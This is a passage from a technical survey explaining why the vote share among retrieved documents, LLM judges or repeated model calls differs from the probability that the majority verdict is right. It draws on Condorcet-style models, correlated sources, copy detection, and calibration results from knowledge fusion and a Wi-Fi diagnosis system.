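A program without a good prior can still report how much the tally should shift a given prior. List calls the factor (p/(1 − p))^(h−k) the degree of support for a hypothesis. This factor doesn't depend on the prior, and at an accuracy of 0.7 it is about 30 for a vote of five to one.

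### How the share and the probability drift apart

Suppose a system keeps retrieving independent documents, each with a 70% chance of being right. By the law of large numbers, the share that favours the true verdict approaches 0.7, the accuracy of each document. With enough documents, that share almost never falls below one half, so the majority is almost certain to be right. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the probability that the majority is right increases with the number of items, counting only odd numbers to avoid ties, and tends to 1.

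| Items, each 70% accurate | Average share of the winning verdict | Probability that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| 11 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 21 | 0.70 | 0.97 |

With one item, the share is always 1, which is much too high. With three, the average share almost equals the average probability, but the share is still off for individual tallies. With an even prior, a three-to-nothing vote has a share of 1 and a probability of 0.93, while a two-to-one vote has a share of 0.67 and a probability of 0.70. From five items on, the share is too low on average, and the gap grows as items are added.

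Assuming an even prior, the majority's share of a split tally equals the correct probability at only one item accuracy. That accuracy is about 0.60 for five against one, 0.55 for ten against two and 0.51 for 50 against ten. The share understates the probability if the items are more accurate than that and overstates it if they are less accurate. So if 60 independent documents split 50 to ten, the share is too low unless the documents are barely more accurate than coin flips.

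The same drift causes trouble for systems that sort shares into bands, because adding documents makes the answer more reliable but a "high confidence" label rarer. Suppose "high confidence" requires a share of at least 0.8 and the item accuracy is 0.7. The true verdict reaches that band 53% of the time with five documents, 24% with 20 and 8% with 50. List proves that this probability tends to zero as documents are added whenever the item accuracy is below the cutoff.

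A cutoff on the margin doesn't have this problem. List calculates the smallest margin that brings the probability to a chosen level, and for 99% his figures include these:

| Item accuracy | Prior 0.5 | Prior 0.25 | Prior 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 115 | 143 | 230 |
| 0.55 | 23 | 29 | 46 |
| 0.60 | 12 | 15 | 23 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.90 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

For example, with an accuracy of 0.6 and a prior of 0.01, tallies of 23 to 0 and 312 to 289 both qualify. But the required margin depends heavily on item accuracy, so a programmer who guesses an accuracy of 0.75 when the true value is 0.55 will set a cutoff of 5 when 23 is needed.

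With more than two possible verdicts, the majority rule becomes a plurality rule, so the true verdict no longer needs support from most of the items. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, independent items still lead to the true verdict in the long run if each is more likely to favour it than any particular wrong one.

The probability then depends on the whole split. If four verdicts are equally likely, the item accuracy is 0.5, and errors fall evenly on the three wrong verdicts, an item is three times as likely to favour the true verdict as any given wrong one. A verdict with *c* items therefore gets a weight of 3^c. The leading verdict has half of the ten items in both a 5, 4, 1, 0 split and a 5, 2, 2, 1 split, but its probability is 0.74 in the first and 0.92 in the second.

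### Items that differ in accuracy

Documents are rarely all equally reliable. If item *i* has accuracy *p_i*, its vote multiplies or divides the odds by p_i/(1 − p_i). On the log-odds scale that Wu used, the votes add up:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{votes})}{P(\text{no} \mid \text{votes})} = \log\frac{r}{1-r} + \sum_i x_i \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

where *x_i* is +1 for a "yes" and −1 for a "no". Wu's formula reduces to this one when every item picks a side and is equally accurate under both verdicts.

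Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush showed in 1982 that a vote with these weights is right more often than any other rule if the items are independent, the prior is even and the accuracies are known. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, point out that the even prior is easy to replace with an estimate, which leaves independence as the only truly restrictive assumption.

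An item with an accuracy of 0.6 has a weight of 0.41, and one with an accuracy of 0.9 has a weight of 2.20, more than five times as much. Suppose the five documents that favour "yes" are news articles, each with an accuracy of 0.6, and the one that favours "no" is the company's own filing, with an accuracy of 0.9. With an even prior, the odds of "yes" are 1.5⁵/9, or 0.84, and the probability is 0.46. The filing slightly outweighs the five articles combined, although the vote share for "yes" is still 0.83.

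An item with an accuracy of 0.5 has a weight of zero, and an item with a lower accuracy has a negative weight. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, applies the formula to panels of language models that judge which of two answers is better. A judge that is right 30% of the time is as useful as one that is right 70% of the time, if the program has that accuracy figure and counts each of the judge's votes for the other answer. An ordinary majority rule counts each vote for the answer the judge chose, which is the wrong one 70% of the time.

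If all the accuracies are equal, so are the weights, and an ordinary majority picks the best verdict. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) gives repeated answers from one model as an example of this case. The result about majorities covers only which verdict to choose, not how likely that verdict is to be correct.

Imprecise weights may do little harm to the verdict. Berend and Kontorovich compared the log-odds weights with a simpler set, *p_i* − ½, and conjectured from numerical searches that the simpler weights never raise the error rate by more than 1/16, or about six percentage points. The probability is more sensitive to the weights than the verdict is. Doubling every weight leaves the verdict unchanged when the prior is even, but it squares the odds, which turns a probability of 0.8 into 0.94.

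An item's accuracy can also depend on which verdict is true. Suppose a model is too quick to find support. It reads a document correctly 90% of the time if the company changed its auditor but only 60% of the time if it didn't. Each "yes" then multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, while each "no" divides them by 0.6/0.1, or 6. One "no" outweighs two "yes" readings. The margin is 4 in every row of this table, and the prior is even:

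| Items for and against "yes" | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 0.96 |
| 5 and 1 | 0.91 |
| 6 and 2 | 0.78 |
| 7 and 3 | 0.57 |
| 8 and 4 | 0.34 |

At eight against four, the minority verdict is more likely to be correct. If the two accuracies are swapped, the probability of "yes" rises down the table instead, because a mistaken "yes" is then rare. List proves both patterns in general and concludes that neither a fixed margin nor a fixed share can then serve as a cutoff for all numbers of items, so a program has to use both counts.

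### When nobody knows the item accuracy

Romeijn and Atkinson (2009), in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, object to the margin formula with an example of their own. One jury votes 10 to 0 for "guilty", and another votes 56 to 44. The margins are 10 and 12, so the formula favours the divided jury. But if both juries have the same accuracy, something very unusual must have happened in at least one of them. Under their criterion of two standard deviations, a 10–0 vote fits accuracies of about 0.71 and above, and a 56–44 vote fits only those up to about 0.66. (The bounds printed in the paper, 0.79 and 0.61, leave out a factor of two, but the ranges don't overlap either way.)

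Their explanation is that a vote is also evidence about how easy the question is. A close vote suggests that the jurors find the question hard, while a unanimous one suggests that the answer is fairly clear. The margin formula can't account for this because it treats the accuracy as known.

Romeijn and Atkinson therefore keep independence but assume only that the items share some accuracy between 0.5 and 1, with every value in that range equally likely at first. They also assume an even prior. Let *θ* be the probability that an item favours "yes". If "yes" is true, *θ* is the accuracy and lies above one half. If "no" is true, *θ* is one minus the accuracy and lies below one half. Before the vote, all values of *θ* from 0 to 1 are equally likely. After *h* items for "yes" and *k* for "no", the probability of "yes" is the updated probability that *θ* exceeds one half:

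$$P(\text{yes} \mid h, k) = \frac{(h+k+1)!}{h!\,k!}\int_{1/2}^{1} \theta^{h}(1-\theta)^{k}\,d\theta$$

This can be calculated by hand, because the probability that "yes" is wrong equals the chance of getting at least *h* + 1 heads in *h* + *k* + 1 tosses of a fair coin. With five votes for "yes" and one against, that means at least six heads in seven tosses, which happens in 8 of the 128 sequences. The probability of "yes" is therefore 1 − 8/128, or about 0.94.

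| Items for and against | Share | Margin formula, accuracy 0.6 | Unknown accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 5 and 1 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| 10 and 2 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 10 and 0 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.9995 |
| 56 and 44 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| 507 and 493 | 0.51 | 0.997 | 0.67 |

The unanimous jury now supports a higher probability than the divided one, and List's 507–493 majority provides much weaker support than before. As the number of items grows, the probability falls towards one half if the margin stays the same, but still tends to 1 if the majority's share stays the same. The probability depends on both the share and the number of items, so the share alone again cannot be read as the probability.

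The high figures for small tallies come partly from the prior on accuracy, under which 0.95 is as likely as 0.55. Someone who knows that the accuracy is 0.6 on this kind of question should use the margin formula, which Romeijn and Atkinson agree is valid when the accuracy is known. They also suggest a prior concentrated near one half for anyone who suspects that unanimity in a small group comes from imitation.

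What usually happens in practice lies between the two models. A developer may know the average accuracy over many questions but not the accuracy on the question at hand. Suppose documents are right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 50% of the time on the other half, an average of 70%. Five against one then gives a probability of 0.83, and ten against two gives 0.94. Putting the average of 0.7 into the margin formula gives 0.97 and 0.999, which is far too confident. (The match between 0.83 and the share is a coincidence.)

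This problem arises because all the items on a question share the same accuracy. If each item instead had its own unknown accuracy, drawn separately from the range between 0.5 and 1, one item's vote would give no information about another's accuracy. The margin formula would then hold exactly with the average accuracy of 0.75, and a vote of five to one would give a probability of 0.99.

### When the share is the right probability

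In a companion paper, List (2003), in *What is special about the proportion?*, asks what would have to be true for the share to determine the probability, regardless of the number of items. He keeps Condorcet's other assumptions but lets the item accuracy depend on the number of items *n*. The share is then sufficient only if the accuracy falls in one particular way:

$$p(n) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k/n}}$$

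for some positive constant *k*. With *k* = 2.41, for instance, the accuracy is 0.60 for six items, 0.55 for 12 and 0.51 for 60, the same values at which a share of 0.83 was right for each of those tallies. Even so, the probability is a function of the share and not the share itself. With the same *k* and an even prior, a share of 0.67 gives a probability of 0.69, and unanimity gives 0.92.

Items could plausibly become less accurate as their number grows. List suggests that jurors might make less effort in a larger jury, and a search program may have to include worse documents to find more of them. But his result requires all the items to become less accurate together, at exactly this rate, and adding worse documents to the end of a list would not make the earlier ones less accurate. Accuracy also falls too fast for the jury theorem to hold, so a larger number of items no longer makes the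 majority almost certain to be right. List could not say whether any real group behaves like this.

A vote share can also be exactly right when the items describe alternative cases, only one of which applies. Suppose a user asks whether "Mercury Holdings" changed its auditor, and six companies have that name. The system finds one completely reliable document about each company, and five of the six companies changed their auditor. If the user is equally likely to mean any of the six, the probability of "yes" is 5/6. The share matches this probability because it averages over the six companies, rather than combining six pieces of evidence about one company.

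*Every pooling rule has its world* develops this distinction for two sources that each report a probability. *Every pooling rule has its world* shows that the right way to combine the reports depends on what they describe:

| What the two reports are | Correct rule | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.3 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities in two equally likely cases, one of which applies | Average them | 0.80 | 0.55 |
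| Probabilities from independent evidence on one question, with an even prior | Multiply the odds | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Chances that two independent attempts succeed, where one success is enough | One minus the chance that both fail | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Chances that two attempts succeed, where the better one succeeds whenever the other does | Take the larger | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Condorcet's formula belongs in the second row because a vote from an item with accuracy 0.8 is equivalent to a report of 0.8 when the prior is even. A vote share is an average of reports that are all either 0 or 1, so it belongs in the first row. Averaging is correct for the situation in that row, but not for combining independent evidence about a single question.

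Multiplying the odds from two reports counts the prior twice, because each report already includes it. If the prior isn't 0.5, the product therefore has to be divided once by the prior odds. Two reports of 0.8 that started from a prior of 0.3 should give 0.97, while the uncorrected product gives 0.94.

The paper also simulates how much a mismatched rule worsens predictions, using a logarithmic score that, like the Brier score, is best on average when the stated probability is the true one. With independent evidence, averaging lost 21% of the possible improvement over always reporting 0.5. When the reports described alternative cases, multiplying the odds scored worse than always reporting 0.5.

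Checking how often the verdicts are right would not reveal either mistake. Averaging the two reports and multiplying their odds both favour "yes" exactly when the reports add up to more than 1, so the two methods always give the same verdict and differ only in their probabilities.

These simulations involve only two reports, from sources that follow known rules. A developer with six retrieved documents would first have to find out how they relate to one another. The documents may also share some of their evidence, and *Every pooling rule has its world* finds that no single weight on the log-odds fully corrects for that, even with two sources.

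## What a majority is worth when the items share a source or an error

Suppose the five documents that support the auditor change are news articles that all reword one press release, while the document against it is based on separate reporting. There are then only two independent sources, one on each side. If they are equally accurate, they cancel out, and a prior probability of 0.2 for "yes" stays at 0.2. The formula for independent items would give 0.88 at an item accuracy of 0.7, and the vote share is still 0.83.

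Even a slight suspicion of copying should make a reader much less confident. Suppose "yes" and "no" start out equally likely, each article is right with probability 0.7, and the prior chance that the five articles share an origin is 10%. If all five say "yes", the chance of a shared origin rises to 47%, because copies always agree and five independent articles seldom do. The probability of "yes" is then 0.75, compared with 0.97 if copying were impossible.

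### Many readers of the same evidence

Items can also share an error without copying one another. If 100 people separately read the same outdated annual report, most of them will probably make the same mistake. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) analyzes how reliable a majority is in such cases.

In Condorcet's model, the truth affects each vote directly. In Dietrich and List's model, the truth affects the evidence, which in turn affects the votes, so the votes are independent only once the evidence is known. Suppose an outsider knows that a defendant is guilty and sees the first ten jurors vote "not guilty". The outsider will infer that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh juror to vote the same way. Condorcet's independence assumption rules out this inference.

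In this model, each body of evidence has an ideal interpretation, which is the verdict that the best possible reader would reach without knowing the truth. Each juror reaches this verdict with a probability above one half. The ideal interpretation can still be wrong, for example if the wind blew an innocent person's hair to the crime scene. As the jury grows, the majority becomes almost certain to match the ideal interpretation, so the probability that the majority is right approaches the probability that the evidence isn't misleading. Adding jurors reduces the effect of individual misreadings but not the effect of misleading evidence, because all the jurors see the same evidence.

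The same ceiling applies to the probability that a reader can infer from the votes. Let *p* be the probability that a vote matches the ideal interpretation, *g* the probability that the evidence isn't misleading (the same for both verdicts, for simplicity), *r* the prior and *m* the margin for "yes". Dietrich and List's result then becomes

$$\frac{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{votes})}{P(\text{no} \mid \text{votes})} = \frac{r}{1-r}\cdot\frac{gL + (1-g)}{(1-g)L + g}, \qquad L = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{m}$$

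If *g* is 1, this is Condorcet's formula. Otherwise, the second fraction cannot exceed *g*/(1 − *g*), however large the margin. The table uses *p* = 0.7 and *g* = 0.9.

| Margin | Independent items, even prior | Shared evidence, even prior | Shared evidence, prior 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.9998 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.90 | 0.69 |

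If a court requires a probability above 0.95, no majority in this table's shared-evidence columns is large enough. Dietrich and List note that even ten million unanimous jurors could fall short of such a standard. Raising the probability further would require a second source that doesn't depend on the first, rather than another reading of the same source.

Condorcet's formula requires that readings be independent and that each be right more than half the time. Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, explains why both assumptions can't be justified at once. Over many companies and many reports, it is reasonable to assume that readings are right more than half the time, but the readings of each report are then correlated. Separate readings of one particular report are independent once that report is fixed, but they are mostly right only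 if the report isn't misleading, which nobody can check without finding out the true answer some other way.

Dependence doesn't always create a ceiling. The statistician Philip Boland studied groups with an opinion leader in 1989, and his result carries over to partial copying. Suppose each article repeats the press release with probability *c* and otherwise reports independent findings of accuracy *p*. If the press release is wrong, an article is right with probability (1 − *c*)*p*. A large majority will still be right as long as this exceeds one half, which means

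$$c < 1 - \frac{1}{2p}$$

At an accuracy of 0.7, the limit is about 29%. Below that limit, adding articles makes the majority almost certain to be right, but above it, the majority among many articles is right only when the press release is right, which is 70% of the time.

### The effective number of items

Survey statisticians often convert correlated items into an equivalent number of independent ones, using a formula named after Leslie Kish:

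$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Here *ρ* is the average correlation between the errors of two items. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the items always err together. Correlation makes the average of *n* votes vary more from question to question, and *n*_eff is the number of independent votes whose average would vary as much. Ten items with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8 independent items. A thousand would be worth just under two, because *n*_eff can't exceed 1/*ρ*, which is 2 here.

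Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine language models that judged whether one sentence follows from another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied it to ten judges that chose the better of two answers. Those judges were five small models, each used with two prompts. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports a similar figure for a panel that checks product labels for online shops.

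| Panel | Items | Average correlation | Effective number | Most that more items could reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 10 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |

When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, but the formula for independent judges predicts 99.99%. Some of these shared errors may be defensible readings, because Kohli treated the majority view of 100 human annotators as correct and included many sentences on which the annotators disagreed.

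The effective number measures how much the average vote varies, and its formula doesn't include accuracy. Hossain and colleagues warn that it doesn't predict how often the majority is right. On 400 pairs of answers, their ten small judges had an effective number of 3.75, but the majority was right 60% of the time, with ties counted as errors. Three much stronger models had an effective number of 1.4, and their majority was right 93% of the time.

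The formula also averages over different patterns of dependence. In the auditor example, ten of the 15 pairs of documents are copies of each other and have a correlation of 1, while the other five have a correlation of 0. The average is 0.67, which gives an effective number of about 1.4. This is less than two, the number of independent sources, because the formula describes a plain count, in which the copied press release has five times the weight of the other source. Counting each source once raises the effective number to two.

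Hossain and colleagues found that when they concentrated errors in a small group of judges, the average measured correlation could fall even as the majority became less reliable. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* proves that if a hidden factor affects all the judges, a rule that treats their votes as independent can remain worse than the best possible rule, however many judges vote.

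### Finding and discounting copies

If copying causes the dependence, a program can try to find the copies and count each original once. The best-known evidence on how well this works comes from research on data sources that predates today's language models. In *Truth Finding on the Deep Web*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2012) collected figures from 55 websites about shares and 38 about flights in 2011. They took a plain vote on each figure, such as a departure time, by choosing the value that the most websites gave.

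The researchers recognised copying mostly from signs on the websites. Some named a partner or displayed its logo, some embedded another site's search form, and some forwarded queries to another site. Each group of sites that shared data had almost identical data. The largest group consisted of 11 stock websites that took their data from one company, Financial Content. There were five groups of flight websites, and the accuracy of their data ranged from 53% to 93%.

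Keeping one randomly chosen site from each group raised the accuracy of the plain vote from 90.8% to 92.3% for shares and from 86.4% to 92.7% for flights. The gain was larger for flights because more of the copied flight data was wrong.

Li and colleagues also tested an automatic method that infers copying from the data, mainly from shared errors. Two accurate websites will often agree because there is only one true departure time, but they are unlikely to arrive independently at the same wrong one. Shared errors are much weaker evidence of copying for yes-or-no verdicts, which can be wrong in only one way. Two independent sources with an accuracy of 0.8 will give the same wrong answer to 4% of yes-or-no questions, but to only 0.04% of questions with 100 equally likely wrong answers.

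| Method, on one day's data | Shares | Flights |
|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | 90.8% | 86.4% |
| Plain vote without the known copies | 92.3% | 92.7% |
| Votes weighted by estimated accuracy | 93.0% | 83.3% |
| The same, with automatic discounting of copies | 89.2% | 94.3% |

For flights, discounting copies corrected about half of the plain vote's mistakes. Weighting the websites by estimated accuracy without looking for copies made the results worse. The program estimated a site's accuracy from how often it agreed with the winning values. Groups of copying sites won many votes, so they looked accurate, while sites with the correct values looked unreliable.

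For shares, the plain vote did better than automatic discounting, and it stayed ahead over a month of data (92.2% against 88.4% on average). Most of the copied share data was accurate, so counting it repeatedly did little harm. The automatic method also treated numbers very close to the true value as errors, so it wrongly flagged many independent websites as copiers. The comparison may somewhat favor the plain vote, because Li and colleagues set the "true" share figures by a vote among five popular financial websites. When they supplied the method with measured accuracies and the known copies, it reached about 96% for both shares and flights.

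### Repeated calls to one model

A program can also create evidence items by asking one model the same question several times. No call copies another, but they all depend on what the model has learned and how it interprets the question. Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, analyses how much a majority vote over such calls can improve accuracy when there are two possible answers.

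Let *q* be the probability that one call answers a particular question correctly. Calls on that question are independent, but *q* differs between questions. The probability that a strict majority of 2*n* + 1 calls is correct is

$$P_n(q) = \sum_{\ell=n+1}^{2n+1} \binom{2n+1}{\ell}\, q^{\ell}(1-q)^{2n+1-\ell}$$

As in the jury theorem, the probability that the majority is correct rises towards 1 with more calls if *q*, the chance that a single call is correct, is above one half, and falls towards 0 if *q* is below it. Repeated calls therefore reveal which answer the model gives more often, much as a very large jury finds the ideal interpretation of its evidence. As the number of calls grows, accuracy approaches the proportion of questions that the model gets right more often than wrong, ignoring questions on which it is exactly even.

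Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly with one call. If it always gets the same 70% right, voting changes nothing. If instead every question has the same 70% chance *q* of being answered correctly on each call, a majority of three calls is right 78.4% of the time. Liu distinguishes these cases by the correlation *ρ* between the correctness of two calls on the same question, which is 1 when the model always gets the same questions wrong and 0 when *q* is the same for every question. Two calls per question on a labelled set are enough to estimate *ρ*.

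If the average accuracy *μ* is above one half, three votes are guaranteed to beat one call exactly when

$$\rho < 1 - \frac{1}{2\mu}$$

This has the same form as the limit on copying and is again about 0.29 at an accuracy of 0.7. The correlation is below the limit when pairs of calls with exactly one correct answer are more than twice as common as pairs with two wrong answers. Above the limit, voting may help or hurt, depending on how *q* varies. With an average accuracy of 0.7 and a correlation of 0.5, Liu's bounds allow the accuracy to approach anything from 49% to 91% as the number of calls grows without limit. The effective number is 2 throughout that range.

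Liu tested three small models at three temperatures, a setting that controls how random their answers are. One task was to decide whether two questions were duplicates, and the other was to decide whether a sentence answered a question. Each had 8,192 examples, with five calls per example. The correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.98 across the 18 combinations, four of which appear here:

| Model and temperature | Task | Accuracy of one call | Correlation | Change with five votes, in points |
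|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 0.2 | Duplicates | 65.3% | 0.87 | −0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 2.0 | Duplicates | 60.2% | 0.23 | +2.57 |
| Phi-4-mini, 2.0 | Sentence answers question | 80.2% | 0.52 | +1.98 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 0.2 | Sentence answers question | 84.2% | 0.98 | −0.03 |

For Qwen at the low temperature, five calls have an effective number of 1.02, so a unanimous vote is hardly more informative than a single answer. Two calls differed in correctness on only 0.6% of the examples, and a majority of three can change accuracy by at most half that rate, or 0.3 percentage points.

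Raising the temperature makes the calls less correlated, but it can also make each one less accurate. With Llama on the duplicates task, the majority of five calls at the high temperature was right about 63% of the time, compared with 65% for a single call at the low temperature. Varying the wording of the question had a similar drawback in another test. Phi-4-mini's calls then differed enough for a majority of three to add 4.65 points, but the resulting accuracy of 81.2% was still below the 84.3% from a single call with a plain question.

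These results come from small models and yes-or-no tasks, so the numbers may not carry over to other systems. The analysis also requires every call to generate a new answer. If the software returns a stored answer to a repeated question, the vote counts the same answer again.

### When agreement is evidence of reliability

Agreement within one source can be stronger evidence than it has looked so far, because consistent answers can also suggest that the source is reliable. *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002) analyses this possibility for scientific instruments. Hartmann and Bovens (2001) show that repeated results from one instrument can support a hypothesis more than the same results from several independent instruments.

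In a simple version of their model, a source is reliable with probability *t* and then always gives the true answer. Otherwise it answers at random, with a probability *a* of "yes" each time. Suppose *t* and *a* are both 0.2, and "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be true beforehand. An unreliable source gives "yes" twice only 4% of the time, so two "yes" answers from one source raise the probability that it is reliable from 0.2 to 0.76, and the probability that "yes" is true from 0.5 to 0.88. One "yes" from each of two independent sources raises the probability that "yes" is true only to 0.84, because there is no repeated answer to suggest that either source is reliable.

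Under these assumptions, asking one source twice is better than asking two sources once each whenever (1 − *t*)(1 − *a*) is greater than one half. This requires that the source is fairly likely to be unreliable and that an unreliable source says "yes" fairly rarely. If *t* and *a* are both 0.5, two independent sources are better, giving a probability of 0.90, compared with 0.83 for one source asked twice.

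The argument also depends on how unreliable sources behave. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, replaces random errors with systematic bias and finds that independent sources are again better. Suppose an unreliable source picks one answer, choosing "yes" with probability 0.2, and repeats it every time. With the same numbers as before, the probability stays at 0.69 after the first "yes", however often the source repeats it. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) objects that an unreliable source provides no information in either model, and proposes one in which biased sources don't always give the same answer.

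Copied articles clearly fall on Claveau's side of this argument, because a copy repeats errors as well as facts. Repeated calls to a model can fall on either side, as Liu's data show. When Qwen's first answer at the low temperature was wrong, its second was also wrong about 98% of the time, so its consistency was almost no evidence of reliability. For Llama at the high temperature on the duplicates task, the figure was about 54%. Two matching answers from Llama were therefore better evidence that the answer was right than one answer was, even though Llama was the less accurate model.

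## How vote shares over sources and evidence items compare with the truth

Few researchers have compared vote shares over documents or extracted facts with the truth. The largest comparison predates today's language models. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2014), in *From Data Fusion to Knowledge Fusion*, scored 1.6 billion facts that Google's software had extracted from more than a billion web pages, and checked 650 million of them against a database.

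### Facts from a billion web pages

Each fact gave a value for some property of a person or thing, such as 3 July 1962 for Tom Cruise's date of birth. Twelve programs, called extractors, found these facts in text, tables and other parts of the pages. Several extractors could read the same page and disagree about it, so Dong and colleagues counted each pairing of an extractor with a page as one evidence item, which they called a provenance. Their simplest rule, VOTE, is a plain vote share. If the date of birth has *n* provenances and *m* of them give 3 July 1962, that date gets the score

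$$p = \frac{m}{n}$$

They labelled the facts using Freebase, a hand-checked database. They counted a fact as true if Freebase contained it and as false if Freebase had only other values for the same property. If Freebase had no value for that property, they left the fact out. About 200 million of the labelled facts, or 31%, were true.

They compared VOTE with two methods, ACCU and POPACCU, that also estimate how accurate each provenance is. ACCU assumes that provenances are independent and that each property has one true value and 100 equally likely false ones. It works in rounds:

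1. Give every provenance an accuracy of 0.8.
2. Calculate the probability of each value from the accuracies of the provenances.
3. Set each provenance's accuracy to the average probability of the facts it supplied.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for at most five rounds.

POPACCU differs only in taking the frequencies of the false values from the data, so that a widespread mistake gains less from being widespread.

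Step 2 extends the margin formula to many possible values. As Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) explain in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, a follow-up paper, a provenance with accuracy *A* gives the true value with probability *A* and shares the remaining probability equally among the false ones. With 100 false values, each provenance that gives a value multiplies its odds against any other value by

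$$\frac{100A}{1-A}$$

which is 400 at the starting accuracy. In the first round, a value with one provenance and no rival gets a probability of 400/(400 + 100), or 0.8. If two provenances disagree, each value gets 0.44. If seven agree and three others each give a different value, the leading value gets almost exactly 1. The VOTE scores for the leading value in these three cases are 1, 0.5 and 0.7.

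To measure calibration, Dong and colleagues sorted the facts into 21 bins by score and averaged the squared gap between each bin's score and its share of true facts. The weighted version weights each bin by its size, which makes it much like the reliability term of the Brier score. They measured ranking by the area under the precision–recall curve (AUC-PR), which would be about 0.31 here for a random order.

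| Method | Deviation | Weighted deviation | AUC-PR |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOTE | 0.047 | 0.061 | 0.489 |
| ACCU | 0.033 | 0.042 | 0.524 |
| POPACCU | 0.020 | 0.037 | 0.499 |

The typical gap between score and accuracy, taken as the square root of the weighted deviation, is 0.25 for VOTE, 0.20 for ACCU and 0.19 for POPACCU. VOTE did worst on every measure, although it ranked the facts nearly as well as POPACCU. Even POPACCU's typical gap of 19 percentage points is large, so estimating source accuracies reduced the error but left much of it.

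VOTE's calibration curve shows errors in both directions, but the scores were too low over most of the range. Dong and colleagues explain this with an example in which one value has seven provenances and three other values have one each. Unrelated mistakes would rarely produce the same wrong value seven times, so the leading value is probably much more likely to be true than its score of 0.7 suggests.

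The scores were far too high at two points. Only 56% of the facts with a score of 1 were true, and only 37% of those with a score of 0.5. Properties with just one or two provenances get these scores, and faulty extractions often produce such properties. If an extractor misreads a page and attributes a property to the wrong person, there may be no other provenance to contradict it.

ACCU and POPACCU, by contrast, gave probabilities that were too high above about 0.4 and too low below it. POPACCU's curve also had dips at 0.5 and 0.8. The dip at 0.8 comes from the starting value that the researchers chose. If a provenance supplies a single fact and nothing contradicts it, the fact starts with a probability of 0.8, which then becomes the provenance's estimated accuracy, so further rounds change nothing.

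The labels somewhat understate the methods' accuracy. Dong and colleagues examined 20 facts that were labeled false but had received a probability of 1 from an improved version of POPACCU. Ten were correct, in some cases because Freebase listed only some of the true values. If half of the supposed errors among VOTE's top-scoring facts were also correct, the accuracy at a score of 1 would be about 78% instead of 56%, still far below 100%.

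That improved version used websites instead of single pages, separated provenances by the type of fact, dropped those that seemed unreliable, and took the starting accuracies from Freebase. Its weighted deviation was 0.032 and its AUC-PR was 0.557. Facts with a probability above 0.9 were true 94% of the time, but 20% of the facts with a probability below 0.1 were also true. The 94% figure may be slightly too high, because the starting accuracies came from the same Freebase labels as the test.

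### A composite score for Wi-Fi faults

In newer systems, a language model supplies the item verdicts. PROBE, Cisco's Wi-Fi diagnosis system, combines a vote share with several other signals. Henry and colleagues tested it on 87 recordings of network traffic. Two experts had separately reviewed 17 of the recordings, which brought the total to 104 cases.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 analyses each recording in three runs with different instructions and proposes three diagnoses per run. Each diagnosis has one of four verdicts: confirmed fault, plausible fault, insufficient evidence or no fault. The program keeps one diagnosis per run and takes a majority vote. Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, gives a second opinion. In the full system, Claude Opus 4.1 then reads the recording, the candidate diagnoses and the expert's notes, and writes the final diagnosis.

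The composite score is

$$C = 0.75\,(0.40E + 0.30F + 0.30V) + 0.25A$$

and all four inputs lie between 0 and 1:

- *E* is evidence validity. It multiplies the share of cited frames (single transmissions) that exist in the recording by the share of evidence items that the model marked as supporting its verdict.
- *F* is the average overlap between the key frames that two runs cite, meaning the number of frames in both lists divided by the number in either.
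- *V* is the share of runs that gave the most common verdict.
- *A* is agreement with the second model, half for the same verdict and half for overlapping key frames.

Only *V* is an ordinary vote share, and it contributes at most 0.225 to the score. Suppose all three runs give the same verdict, but *E* is 0.5 and the key frames overlap by only 0.3, both between runs and with the second model, which agrees on the verdict. The vote share is 1, while the composite is 0.61. (Another formula in the paper weights the parts somewhat differently.)

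| Score | Outputs tested | Error rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Single run | 16.3% | 0.57 |
| Composite | Majority vote over runs | 25.0% | 0.55 |
| Composite | Full system | 4.0% | 0.41 |

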